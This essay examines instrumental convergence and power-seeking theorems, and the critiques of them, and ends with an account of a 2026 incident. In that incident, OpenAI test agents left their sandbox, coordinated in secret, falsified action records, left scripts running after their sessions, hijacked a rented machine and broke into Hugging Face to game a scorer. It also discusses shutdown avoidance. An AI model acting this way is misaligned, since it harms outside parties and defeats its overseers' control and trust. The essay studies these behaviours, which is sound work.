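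Whether an algorithm can be retargeted also depends on its skill. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't explore well enough to leave the game's first room, so no choice of rewards could have retargeted it to the rest of the game. A better algorithm might stay for the key in the first room when keys are worth more than swords, and fetch a sword from another room when the values are reversed. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that a system too weak to resist shutdown today might resist once it was able. They also name cases in which their results would be no cause for concern, such as an AI whose goals already match human interests, or one whose decisions nobody can retarget.

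### Goals learned in training

These two papers vary the reward function and treat it as the agent's goal. But as Turner himself has argued, training with a reward changes a system without necessarily making it pursue that reward. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked what follows if the agent learns some goal that is merely consistent with its training.

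Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" produce the same behaviour. Both belong to what they call the training-compatible goal set. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent that learned to get to the end runs past it.

The counting argument also applies to a trained agent in a situation it has never met, where one action shuts it down and the others lead to further unfamiliar states. The training rewards don't cover any of these states, so swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another unfamiliar state gives a goal that fits the training equally well. If there are $n$ states that the agent can reach and return to often enough, it avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals compatible with its training, ties aside. With three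 such states the figure is 3/4, as with the two doors.

Fewer goals favour shutdown in this model than that figure suggests, because the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can collect the others repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that moves to a single state and stays there receives a total discounted reward of ten times that state's reward. The theorem guarantees only that at least half of the goals favour staying on, but the share is 95% when the rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

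Krakovna and Kramar assume, for simplicity, that the agent learns a goal, chosen at random from the goals compatible with its training. They also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, and that the discount rate is high. Their last assumption is that no state from training can be reached from the new situation.

The assumptions that seem hardest to accept are that the goal is picked at random from those compatible with training, and that the shutdown state is completely new to the agent. Training might favour some compatible goals over others, which the proof cannot account for. If the shutdown state had come up in training, swapping its reward might change what the agent did during training, and the theorem would no longer apply. Developers who train a system to accept shutdown are trying to create such an exception, but that training may not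 carry over to situations that look nothing like it.

### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney wanted a more general result. He objects that the earlier theorems assume the agent's goal is to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, and that they often assume a particular kind of world. In one older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, an agent moves resources between separate regions under fixed rules. Results that depend on such details lend limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations.

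Tarsney uses decision trees instead. At some points in the tree the agent chooses the branch, and at others chance determines it. Every path ends in one of a finite number of possible outcomes, of which there are at least three. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice it might face, and so gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Being at a point in the tree amounts to having a particular set of lotteries to choose from.

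The agent maximises expected utility, and it is certain that its utilities will not change. Tarsney calls expected utility a substantive assumption, but it concerns how the agent pursues its goals and leaves open what they are. To represent ignorance about the goals, he lets the utility function be random, under three conditions:

- Swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives a utility function that is exactly as likely.
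- No range of utility functions is ruled out in advance.
- The chance that the agent is indifferent between all outcomes is zero.

He then defines three strengths of convergence for a ranking of positions in the tree, based on how a random agent chooses between a higher-ranked position and a lower-ranked one. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution of utilities that meets the three conditions.

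Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can be defined in several ways, and he proves a result for each.

| Notion of power | What the more powerful position offers | How strongly agents converge on it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strictly |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust it in any direction | Absolutely |
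| Permuted inclusion | As inclusion, once the outcomes are relabelled | Only weakly |
| Permuted interiority | As interiority, once the outcomes are relabelled | Strictly |

Suppose one position fixes the chances of three outcomes at a third each, and another lets the agent shift up to five percentage points from any outcome to any other. The second position gives the agent more power in the sense of interiority. An agent there can move five points from its worst outcome to its best, so every agent that prefers one outcome to another would choose that position. Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make the claim that power is useful true but uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they also show that agents will run at least a small risk to gain power in the sense of interiority, and may do so to gain power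 in the sense of inclusion.

Several of the familiar subgoals fit these definitions, with some idealisation. If a surviving agent could always do nothing and get whatever would have happened without it, survival offers everything that destruction does. Free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come closest to interiority, insofar as they help with every goal.

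Relabelling outcomes makes the comparisons more flexible but weakens the results. In one of Tarsney's trees, going up leads to a fixed lottery with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes one, two and three. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If the first two outcomes swap labels, the lottery for going up matches the first of these, so going down offers one extra option. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome one to outcome two and down if it prefers two to one, so a random agent is equally likely to do either, despite the extra option.

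### When power can't be ranked

In real choices, each action nearly always closes off something that another would have left open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent would prefer without further information about the agent's goals.

A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In position B, it can raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. Suppose one outcome is terrible for the agent (utility 0) and the other three are fine (utility 1). Its expected utility is 1 in position A, where it can rule out the terrible outcome, but only 5/6 in position B. If instead one outcome is wonderful (1) and the others are worthless (0), its expected utility is 1/3 in position A and 1/2 in position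 B.

Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". Someone who knows only that the agent's goals are random, in his sense, can't tell which kind is more likely. If most possible agents are easy to please, a random agent will probably choose A, and if most are hard to please, it will probably choose B. Neither position has more power in a sense that would predict the agent's choice. POWER assigns each state a number only after someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions, and that distribution supplies the missing information about goals.

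The gap closes near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, including the best one by its own standard, whether it is easy or hard to please. No position can be better for it, and most are worse. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because slightly reducing what the agent can do only slightly reduces its expected utility.

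How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on how well it expects to do without it. If success brings the agent's best outcome, valued at 1, and failure leaves it with 0, an agent that expects 0.3 without trying should try whenever its chance of success is above 30%. An agent that expects 0.95 without trying should decline even a 90% chance.

Tarsney concludes that the convergence thesis is most informative about futures in which AI systems have superhuman abilities and a good chance at near-absolute power. It may be fairly uninformative about futures in which they live in a world much like the present human one, where even the strongest can't hope for such power, and where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things people want, such as a quiet private life.

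Tarsney leaves several questions open. An agent might dislike the act of seeking power, in which case no goal could be absolutely convergent, although someone who did not know its preferences would have no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. The theorems also concern the power to bring things about, which one agent can have without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers but would each accept any other suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power does limit another's, but his proofs do not cover that case. He also does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

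### Arguments that do not count goals

Anyone who doubts that AI goals resemble a random draw can also doubt what these theorems predict. Some recent work tries to avoid that assumption. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) traces power-seeking to a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep many actions available, so an agent might seek power even when power wouldn't help it gain any outside reward. Its agents are highly idealised, with unlimited computing power and memory.

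*The Veto Variable*, a preprint from August 2026, starts from the premise that a human override can cut an AI's work short, just as an off-switch can. An agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected therefore does better, other things being equal, when people are less likely to override it. The argument doesn't assume a probability distribution over goals, but it excludes goals that depend on the welfare of the people who hold the override. It establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size, so an agent might find that every way of making an override less likely would hinder its goal more than help it.

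## Does the argument show that AI would seek power over people?

None of the theorems mentions people. Getting from "power helps with most goals" to "AI would take power away from humanity" takes further claims. David Thorstad, the philosopher who wrote *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims of rising strength:

1. *Power is useful.* Having power would improve an agent's chances of reaching its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
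2. *Agents would seek power.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
3. *Agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power.* A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue so much that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom's wording doesn't separate the first two, since he infers from something being helpful to agents that they are likely to pursue it. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, rejects this inference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather keep the time it would take and would probably fail. Some people answer that a superintelligence could get power with far fewer drawbacks. Gallow replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so they are already assuming something about its desires. Gallow's reply seems only partly right,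 because an agent's chance of failing depends largely on its skill, even though how much it minds spending a decade on something depends on its desires.

The third claim also depends on how much power an AI would seek. Hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people would find it unappealing even if they could have it. An AI might find it appealing, but that needs a separate argument.

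### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out such an argument step by step in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world. And the model is accurate enough to tell them what they could gain from having power over people. He argues that by 2070:

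1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
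6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold. In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all six would come true at about 5%, an estimate he called highly unstable. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The total is the product of six probabilities, so two people who differ slightly on each premise can disagree a lot about the total. If every premise had a 60% chance given the ones before it, the total would be 4.7%, and at 70% each it would be 11.8%. (The 60% and 70% are illustrative, not Carlsmith's own figures.)

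Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to explain why a misaligned system would seek power. Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the AI isn't trying to get more computers or to stop anyone from removing it. Power-seeking worries him more because the system would be working against the people trying to fix the problem, which nuclear contamination doesn't do, however hard it is to clean up.

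Carlsmith's version of the thesis is that if a system of this type makes plans in pursuit of bad objectives, we should expect by default that it would sometimes seek power in unintended ways. This could be true even if the system would seek power only in response to some bizarre event that never happens. Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned only if no physically possible input would make it misbehave because of its objectives, so such a system would not qualify. The fourth premise is stronger because it requires that deployed systems actually receive inputs that lead them to seek power.

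People who accept the argument often compare humans with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far that process could go wrong.

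### How misaligned would an AI have to be?

Thorstad thinks an AI's values would have to be very wrong for it to seek catastrophic amounts of power. As he reads it, the usual informal case is that people will deploy misaligned agents and that misaligned agents would seek such power. But an AI that cares slightly too much about humans drinking green tea is misaligned, and nobody would expect it to overthrow a government. The conclusion requires one of two much worse faults. The AI might count the disempowerment of humanity as far less bad than it should ("catastrophic underweighting"), or it might value something else so highly that getting enough of it would outweigh the harm ("rapid swamping").

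Suppose an AI's utility function subtracts 1,000 points for disempowering humanity and adds one point for every paperclip factory. The AI would take over if doing so let it run 2,000 extra factories, but it never would if its points for factories were capped at 500. Swamping is therefore mainly a danger when a goal has no upper limit or a very high one.

Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. One system, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them as fast as possible and then deforested places with fewer trees. But he argues that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the misalignment the argument needs. He expects that AI, like people, will make fewer such mistakes as it learns from a wider range of situations.

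Thorstad also doubts stories in which an AI takes a crude instruction literally. In one of Russell's stories, a superintelligence is told to cure cancer quickly, so it gives everyone tumours in order to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would do this. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

That exchange is good evidence against stories in which the machine doesn't understand what people mean, but weak evidence about what a capable machine would do. An agent can understand a moral rule without caring about it, and one that planned to break the rule would have a reason to give the same answer. Thorstad himself lists deception among the reasons bad goals may be hard to detect.

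The strongest reply to him is about what future training will reward. Suppose a company trains systems on projects that last months and rewards them for results. A system that learns to secure extra computing time, keep its access and avoid interruptions may succeed more often, whatever the project, so training could reinforce those habits without anyone asking for them. But the company could also penalise a system for taking resources without permission. How often it would notice depends on its training methods and can't be settled by reasoning about goals in general.

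### Can the theorems close the gap?

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that they support a different claim. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people couldn't switch off an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it had started trying. A desire for options also doesn't obviously lead to the resource-gathering that Turner and colleagues conjecture. Gallow argues that disempowering people could even reduce an AI's options, because it might leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with. And since Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, an AI that wants to save the whales has as much reason to seek it as any other AI.

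A defender can answer that an AI might disempower people as a side effect of gathering resources, but this answer relies on assumptions about the AI's goals and strength that don't come from the theorems.

In his next objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any of these states to any other but can never leave the network, and in each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that going to Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going anywhere else.

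Either possibility is a problem for the argument's defenders. If AI systems really would go to Dreamland, the danger is easy to prevent. If they would instead treat all kinds of sheep-counting as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what they would do, and the theorem's result about shutdown loses its support too.

The second answer is surely right, and it weakens the argument less than it might seem to. An AI with a goal in the outside world can't achieve it in Dreamland, however many ways there are to count sheep there. But this is the informal argument about the coffee robot, which the theorem was supposed to improve on. Some of Tarsney's results avoid the problem because they compare one position with another that offers all the same options and more. An agent that could still enter Dreamland tomorrow loses options by entering today, however big Dreamland is.

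The last objection is about shuffling rewards among states. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. If those values are shuffled among the four actions, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the arrangements. This doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his genes and upbringing didn't set his values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making him more dangerous. He thinks the same holds for an AI that has learned its values from reasonably good, though imperfect, training.

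Krakovna and Kramar's theorem partly answers Thorstad's objection by counting only goals that fit the AI's training. The objection still applies to their random choice among those goals, but it weakens as the AI's situation becomes less familiar.

### What if an AI's desires were random?

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad attacks. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what we could infer about her choices from her rationality alone. He allows that real AI may differ, suggesting that a system trained for a task may well be more likely to want to do that task than to want any other particular thing. But if the convergence thesis fails for Sia, our ignorance of an AI's goals can't support it.

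The argument fails for some desires. Gallow describes an AI, Sia, who wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes her want only to press the other one. If she presses the right button, she will then press the left, so she has no reason to protect her present goal.

A thesis about what is likely can survive a few such cases. To test it, Gallow gives a desirability score to every complete way the world might turn out. "Random" then means three things:

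- No outcome has a higher expected score than any other.
- A score is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the scores of some outcomes reveals nothing about the scores of others.

Under these conditions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. For example, it is as likely to prefer seizing a power station as leaving it alone.

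With three or more options, differences appear. Gallow finds that Sia is more likely to choose an option the less it leaves to chance. To show this, he adds the assumption that the scores follow the same bell curve. The spread of possible values for an option $A$ is then proportional to

$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{W} P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that choosing $A$ leads to outcome $W$. If $A$ leads to one outcome for certain, this equals 1. If it could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, it equals 1/2, because good and bad scores partly cancel out. A wider spread makes an option more likely to be the best on offer, and also more likely to be the worst.

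Suppose Sia has one option with a certain outcome and two that each have four equally likely outcomes. She picks the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. Gallow proves that, when Sia can care about every difference between her options, each of $n$ options has at least a $1/2^{\,n-1}$ chance of being chosen. With three options, that minimum is 25% each, so the bias can't raise any option's chance above 50%.

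This bias doesn't match Bostrom's list very well. If Sia improves her own mind, she can't foresee what the improved version will choose, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Her survival may also leave more to chance if she is very disruptive.

Gallow finds two other biases when Sia has to make a series of choices. One is towards keeping her present desires, as Bostrom expected. The other is towards options that give her more choices later, which sometimes overlaps with seeking power but is not the same thing. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources as such, and concludes that the biases he does find give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weak support at best.

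Gallow's numbers aren't very comforting, though. If one of Sia's four options is to take power from humanity, his theorem implies at least a 12.5% chance that Sia chooses it. A superintelligence with random desires would be frightening even if its desires didn't converge on anything. Gallow undermines only the idea that instrumental reasoning would push nearly all such agents in the same dangerous direction.

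Much of Gallow's disagreement with the power-seeking theorems comes from how finely Sia can distinguish between outcomes. In his model, an AI that loves calculating pi could also hate taking time off to disempower people, because the break produces a different history of the world. In the models of Turner and colleagues and of Tarsney, an agent can reach the same outcome by more than one route and value it equally each time. An AI that wants only paperclips more closely resembles the agents in these models. It doesn't care which route led to a given pile of clips, so anything that helps on most routes is attractive to it.

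Developers will mostly try to give AI goals like making paperclips, where the result matters more than how the AI achieves it. Gallow's random desires are therefore a poor model of the AI people are likely to build, and he may underestimate convergence. But once the goals come from training, someone who predicts power-seeking can no longer argue from ignorance of what AI will want. They have to say which goals training produces and which ways of achieving them it rules out.

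### Rather than what?

Philosophers used the idea of convergent reasons long before anyone applied it to AI. On one common reading, Kant argued that everyone sometimes needs help whatever their goals are, so everyone has a reason to want a world in which people help one another. Sharadin (2024) notes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument has the same form: an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them.

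Sharadin accepts the first premise but asks what "promotes" means in the second. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but that requires a baseline for comparison. The baseline can't be the chance of success before the action. Suppose an academic called Artie wants tenure and has a 91% chance of getting it, because he will almost certainly publish regularly. Publishing only now and then would lower his chance to 75%, so by this test it works against his goal, even though it is better than publishing nothing, which would leave him with a 0.1% chance. Comparing an action with doing nothing, or with not doing that action, leads to similar problems.

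He solves this by treating every claim about promotion as a comparison. Publishing occasionally promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Bostrom's premise is then incomplete without a stated alternative. Sharadin argues that neither this account of promotion nor its main rival, which is based on fit, supports the frightening conclusion. He also thinks that if such reasons exist, they are probably very weak.

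The objection weakens the informal wording of the thesis more than the mathematics, because an agent that maximises expected utility already compares each action with everything else it could do. But it is still worth asking anyone who uses the thesis which alternative they have in mind. The coffee robot would find some money more useful than none, but it would not find a power station more useful than the price of a coffee. A defender could specify that the AI seizes resources rather than leaving people in control of them, which is the comparison that matters for the risk. It is far less obvious that seizure would be the better option for almost every goal, since that depends on what the AI needs, what people would sell it and how likely it is to lose a conflict over them.

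The thesis yields definite predictions when we specify the goal, the available options and the chances of success, as in the off-switch examples. Without those details, we can use it to predict little about any one machine.

### Would advanced AI have stable goals?

The arguments on both sides all assume an agent with goals. The forum essay *Against Instrumental Convergence* accepts that most utility functions would give a maximising agent the familiar subgoals, but denies that most possible minds are maximisers in the usual sense.

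Even if that is true of possible minds, people won't choose one at random. Grace (2021) points out that abstract arguments for coherence can change a machine only through incentives. An agent with conflicting preferences may gain by making them consistent, and designers who select systems for success may end up with more goal-directed ones. Carlsmith likewise expects people to build planning systems mainly because they are useful. He says he would be substantially comforted to learn that other designs could do the same work. He also tries not to rely on utility functions, so his argument can allow for a planner with fairly inconsistent preferences.

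Some evidence suggests that AI might continue to behave inconsistently. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problems many times and measured whether the errors went in a consistent direction. The errors became more scattered as the tasks got harder. The researchers predicted that AI would sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

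Taking power from humanity would presumably require a long run of consistent decisions, so the finding counts somewhat against the third claim. Kinne objects that the method needs tasks with known right answers, so it can't assess behaviour in open-ended settings, which is where a takeover would happen. Scattered errors may also just mean that a task is too hard for the model, in which case a more capable successor might not make them.

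### How strong does the tendency have to be?

Thorstad holds the argument to a high standard, partly because so much policy is now based on it. He cites Britain's 2023 international summit and a California bill aimed largely at existential risks from AI, and says that concern on this scale should have a correspondingly strong argument to support it.

But his third claim, that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek catastrophic power, may be stronger than the risk argument requires. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises require only that some deployed systems do. Suppose developers build ten unrelated superintelligent systems, and each has a 1% chance of seeking power on that scale. Thorstad's claim would be false of them, yet the chance that at least one seeks it would be 9.6%. The harm would depend on how capable that system is and whether people or the other nine could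 stop it. A weak tendency is thus more worrying in a very capable agent, which needs fewer attempts to succeed.

The weakness of this reply is that the 1% figure needs support. If the convergence thesis doesn't provide it, evidence about particular systems must.

Tarsney's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, written partly in answer to Gallow and Thorstad, uses the thesis to support a more modest conclusion. If agents have some default tendency to seek power and are difficult to align, then developers shouldn't be extremely confident, before releasing a new agent, that training has removed that tendency. Tarsney is unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe, because reliable alignment might not be hard. Gallow thinks the dangers of AI are hard to identify by reasoning alone, and that understanding them will take careful empirical work.

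## Do today's AI systems pursue these subgoals?

Some AI systems do pursue these subgoals, at least when they are stuck on a task and have a long time to work on it. The most detailed evidence comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents sought information, contact with one another and better internet access, although their task did not permit this. It is harder to say why agents behave this way. An agent might collect passwords because it has worked out that they would help, because training rewarded similar behaviour, or because it misunderstood its instructions.

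Two reports from August 2026 cover the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The other report, by OpenAI, is a technical report that also covers how the models behaved during training.

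### The break-in

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked. Under the instructions, any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

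Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. On 8 July an agent with one of the impossible tasks noticed that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared system for installing software, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

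The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check this, so they spent days trying to get around the check.

The agents tried to swap the software they were supposed to attack for an easier version. They also developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications. Some agents tried to find out how the scoring worked by leaving behind scripts that would report to the message board after the agents had submitted their answers and stopped running. Others took over a computer that a cloud company's customer was renting, because it gave them easier access to the internet.

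The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The agents were looking for private data there that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials exposed online, and the next day agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get inside its systems. About 700 agents took part, running code on 41 of the programs that process data for the company's users and downloading four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

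### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and categorized the reasons that appeared in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
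| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These numbers are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did the sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They had six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could investigate, agreed on a list of seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report.

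The two reports disagree somewhat about the agents' main motive. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, and calls this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were trying more to learn how the scorer worked, partly because many were already confident that their task had no solution.

The difference matters for instrumental convergence because a stolen solution helps with one task, while knowledge of the scorer would help with every task in the test, and internet access and credentials would help with much else. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that wanted to increase the "generic capabilities" of the whole group and often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. One leading agent reasoned that other agents' logs might contain something new even if they didn't contain an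 answer, and that it had plenty of budget left to help others.

The agents' behavior comes close to what Bostrom predicted, even if it also counts as reward hacking. Reward hacking describes the end, a passing score obtained the wrong way, while instrumental convergence concerns the means. An agent whose only goal is a passing score could still have a reason to break into a company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". That is true of the goal OpenAI had in mind, which was to measure a skill, but the actions make more sense if the agents' goal was to pass.

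None of this requires ill will, and Omohundro's chess robot has none toward the people it robs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He thought it was finding out what it could do, fairly cautiously.

### How to tell a subgoal from a habit

An agent that seeks something only as a means to an end should pursue it when it expects doing so to help, and stop when it doesn't. Other explanations predict different behaviour.

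| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Instrumental subgoal | The agent seeks the resource only while it seems useful, and agents with other goals seek it too |
| Trained habit | The agent seeks the resource in situations that resemble its training, even when it is no use |
| Imitation of text | The agent acts like an AI in a story when the situation resembles one, whatever its task |
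| Confusion | The agent stops once somebody makes clear what it may do |

More than one of these can be true at once. An agent may have learned a habit precisely because the habit was useful.

**Usefulness.** Tasks that no model had ever solved made up only 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. This fits the instrumental explanation, since an agent that can do its task in the intended way has little need for outside help. But it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work, and an agent with an impossible task has more time to find the board.

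In its reasoning, one agent weighed the benefits of gathering information against the risks. It had invented the scripts that reported back on the scorer and was about to submit its work with an ambitious version in place. It estimated that the script would help in less than 5% of cases and had a more than 10% chance of spoiling the submission, so it deleted the script. An agent that gathered information regardless of the risk would have left it in.

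A better test would be to tell some of the agents that nobody will check how they got the flag. If they want access only because it helps them pass, they should submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone. Wijk and colleagues couldn't try this on the model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had made it unavailable after the incident.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, but this kind of confusion doesn't count against the instrumental explanation. A coffee robot that wrongly believes somebody is about to switch it off has the same reason to disable the switch as one that is right.

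The agents seem to have understood what they were allowed to do. In a sample of transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that many agents recognised the behaviour as unintended and none thought hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR (2025) had similarly reported that earlier models cheated on tests while aware that their users would not want it.

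Clearer instructions do make a large difference, though. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. Better access would presumably be just as useful for passing the test then, so the new set-up seems to change what the model is trying to do or which methods it will consider. The tendency therefore depends partly on how the model is set up.

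OpenAI has fairly strong evidence that training encouraged the behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp on a simulated social media site that had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that its browser had far more control over the machine than it should have had, and used this to change the time, for which it received a reward. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It was also rewarded after it found a way to reach the original and copied it. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, it found that this sort of probing had increased as training went on.

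OpenAI's models have also communicated through unofficial channels. OpenAI trains them to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they generalised from this. In May 2026 an agent in training needed a file from a protein database it couldn't reach. It left a note asking any other agent that found the file to upload it. Other agents began to find such notes and add their own.

I don't think the training evidence settles whether the behaviour is just a habit, because I would expect a trained system to acquire a useful subgoal in more or less the same way.

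The last section described a hypothetical company that rewards its systems for results and so reinforces the habit of securing extra resources, whatever the project. According to OpenAI, something like this happened. People still disagree about how far the behaviour would spread. A narrow habit should show up mainly in situations similar to those in training, such as when a tool is broken or a task can't be done, whereas an agent that reasons about how to achieve its goals could go after resources that never came up in training.

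In the July transcripts, many agents joined whatever project was under way without much thought about whether it would help them. But they also solved problems that were new to the group. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them.

Imitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, and the messages, which mention sacrifice and "permadeath", can read like science fiction. Imitation might explain their tone, but it doesn't easily explain why the activity was so concentrated among the impossible tasks, or why an agent would delete its own script after comparing two probabilities.

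### Did different goals lead to the same place?

The agents in July all had nearly the same goal, a passing score on ExploitGym. Their behaviour is evidence that AI systems pursue instrumental goals, but it provides little evidence about convergence, which is a claim about agents with different goals.

The earlier cases from training are more helpful here. One agent was filling in a spreadsheet, one needed a protein file, one was setting the time on a post and one was copying a piece of software. All four ended up looking for access or help that nobody had given them. The tasks have almost nothing in common except that the agent couldn't finish them, or couldn't easily, with what it had.

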